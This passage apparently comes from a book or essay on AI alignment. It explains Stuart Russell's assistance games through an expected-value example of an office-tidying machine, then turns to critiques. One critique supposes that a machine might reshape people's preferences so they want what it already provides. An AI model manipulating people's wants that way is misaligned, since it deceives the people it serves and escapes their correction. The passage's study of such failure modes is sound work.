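The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed designing AI systems along these lines, using what he calls assistance games. A person and a machine have the same objective, which is to satisfy the person's preferences, but the machine starts out uncertain what those are and has to learn from what the person does. Write θ for a possible set of preferences. The machine chooses the action with the highest value of

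Σ P(θ | the person's behaviour) × U(outcome, θ),

where the sum runs over all the preferences it considers possible. The formula never changes, while the probabilities change with everything the machine learns about the person.

Suppose a machine is tidying an office and finds a pile of papers. Throwing them out is worth 1 if the owner considers them rubbish and −10 if she needs them, and the machine assigns a 20% chance to her needing them. Throwing them out has an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and leaving them is worth 0. Asking her first annoys her slightly, which subtracts 0.1, but lets the machine throw them out only if she doesn't need them. Asking therefore has the highest expected value, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the machine asks. The same reasoning could lead it to study psychology, or to revise its whole idea of what people care about, while pursuing the same fixed objective.

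If the chance that she needs the papers falls below 1%, the machine does better to throw them out without asking. Critics worry that the machine can be certain and wrong, because its starting assumptions are fixed too, including those about how behaviour reveals preferences. If it assumes that people keep everything important in drawers, it will confidently throw out the papers.

More observation may not correct such errors. When someone loses at chess, her moves could mean that she wanted to win and played badly, or that she wanted to lose and played well. As in the coin problem, different mixtures of beliefs, abilities and preferences can produce the same behaviour. People's preferences also change, and it might be easier for a machine that can influence them to make people want what it already provides. A designer would have to say whether the objective refers to what people want now,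 will want later, or would want if they knew more.

Changes of concept can affect this objective too. "What this person wants" is easier to restate in a new theory than a goal about atoms, but a better theory of the brain might contain nothing that corresponds exactly to a preference. Proponents of the obliqueness thesis suspect that people don't have values definite enough for a machine to discover, because reflection and conversation keep remaking those values.

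Deutsch would object instead that the machine still can't decide that something other than human preferences matters. It could consider the question and understand someone who held that view, much as Häggström's stamp dealer understands collectors. But it would act on the view only if the people it served came to share it.
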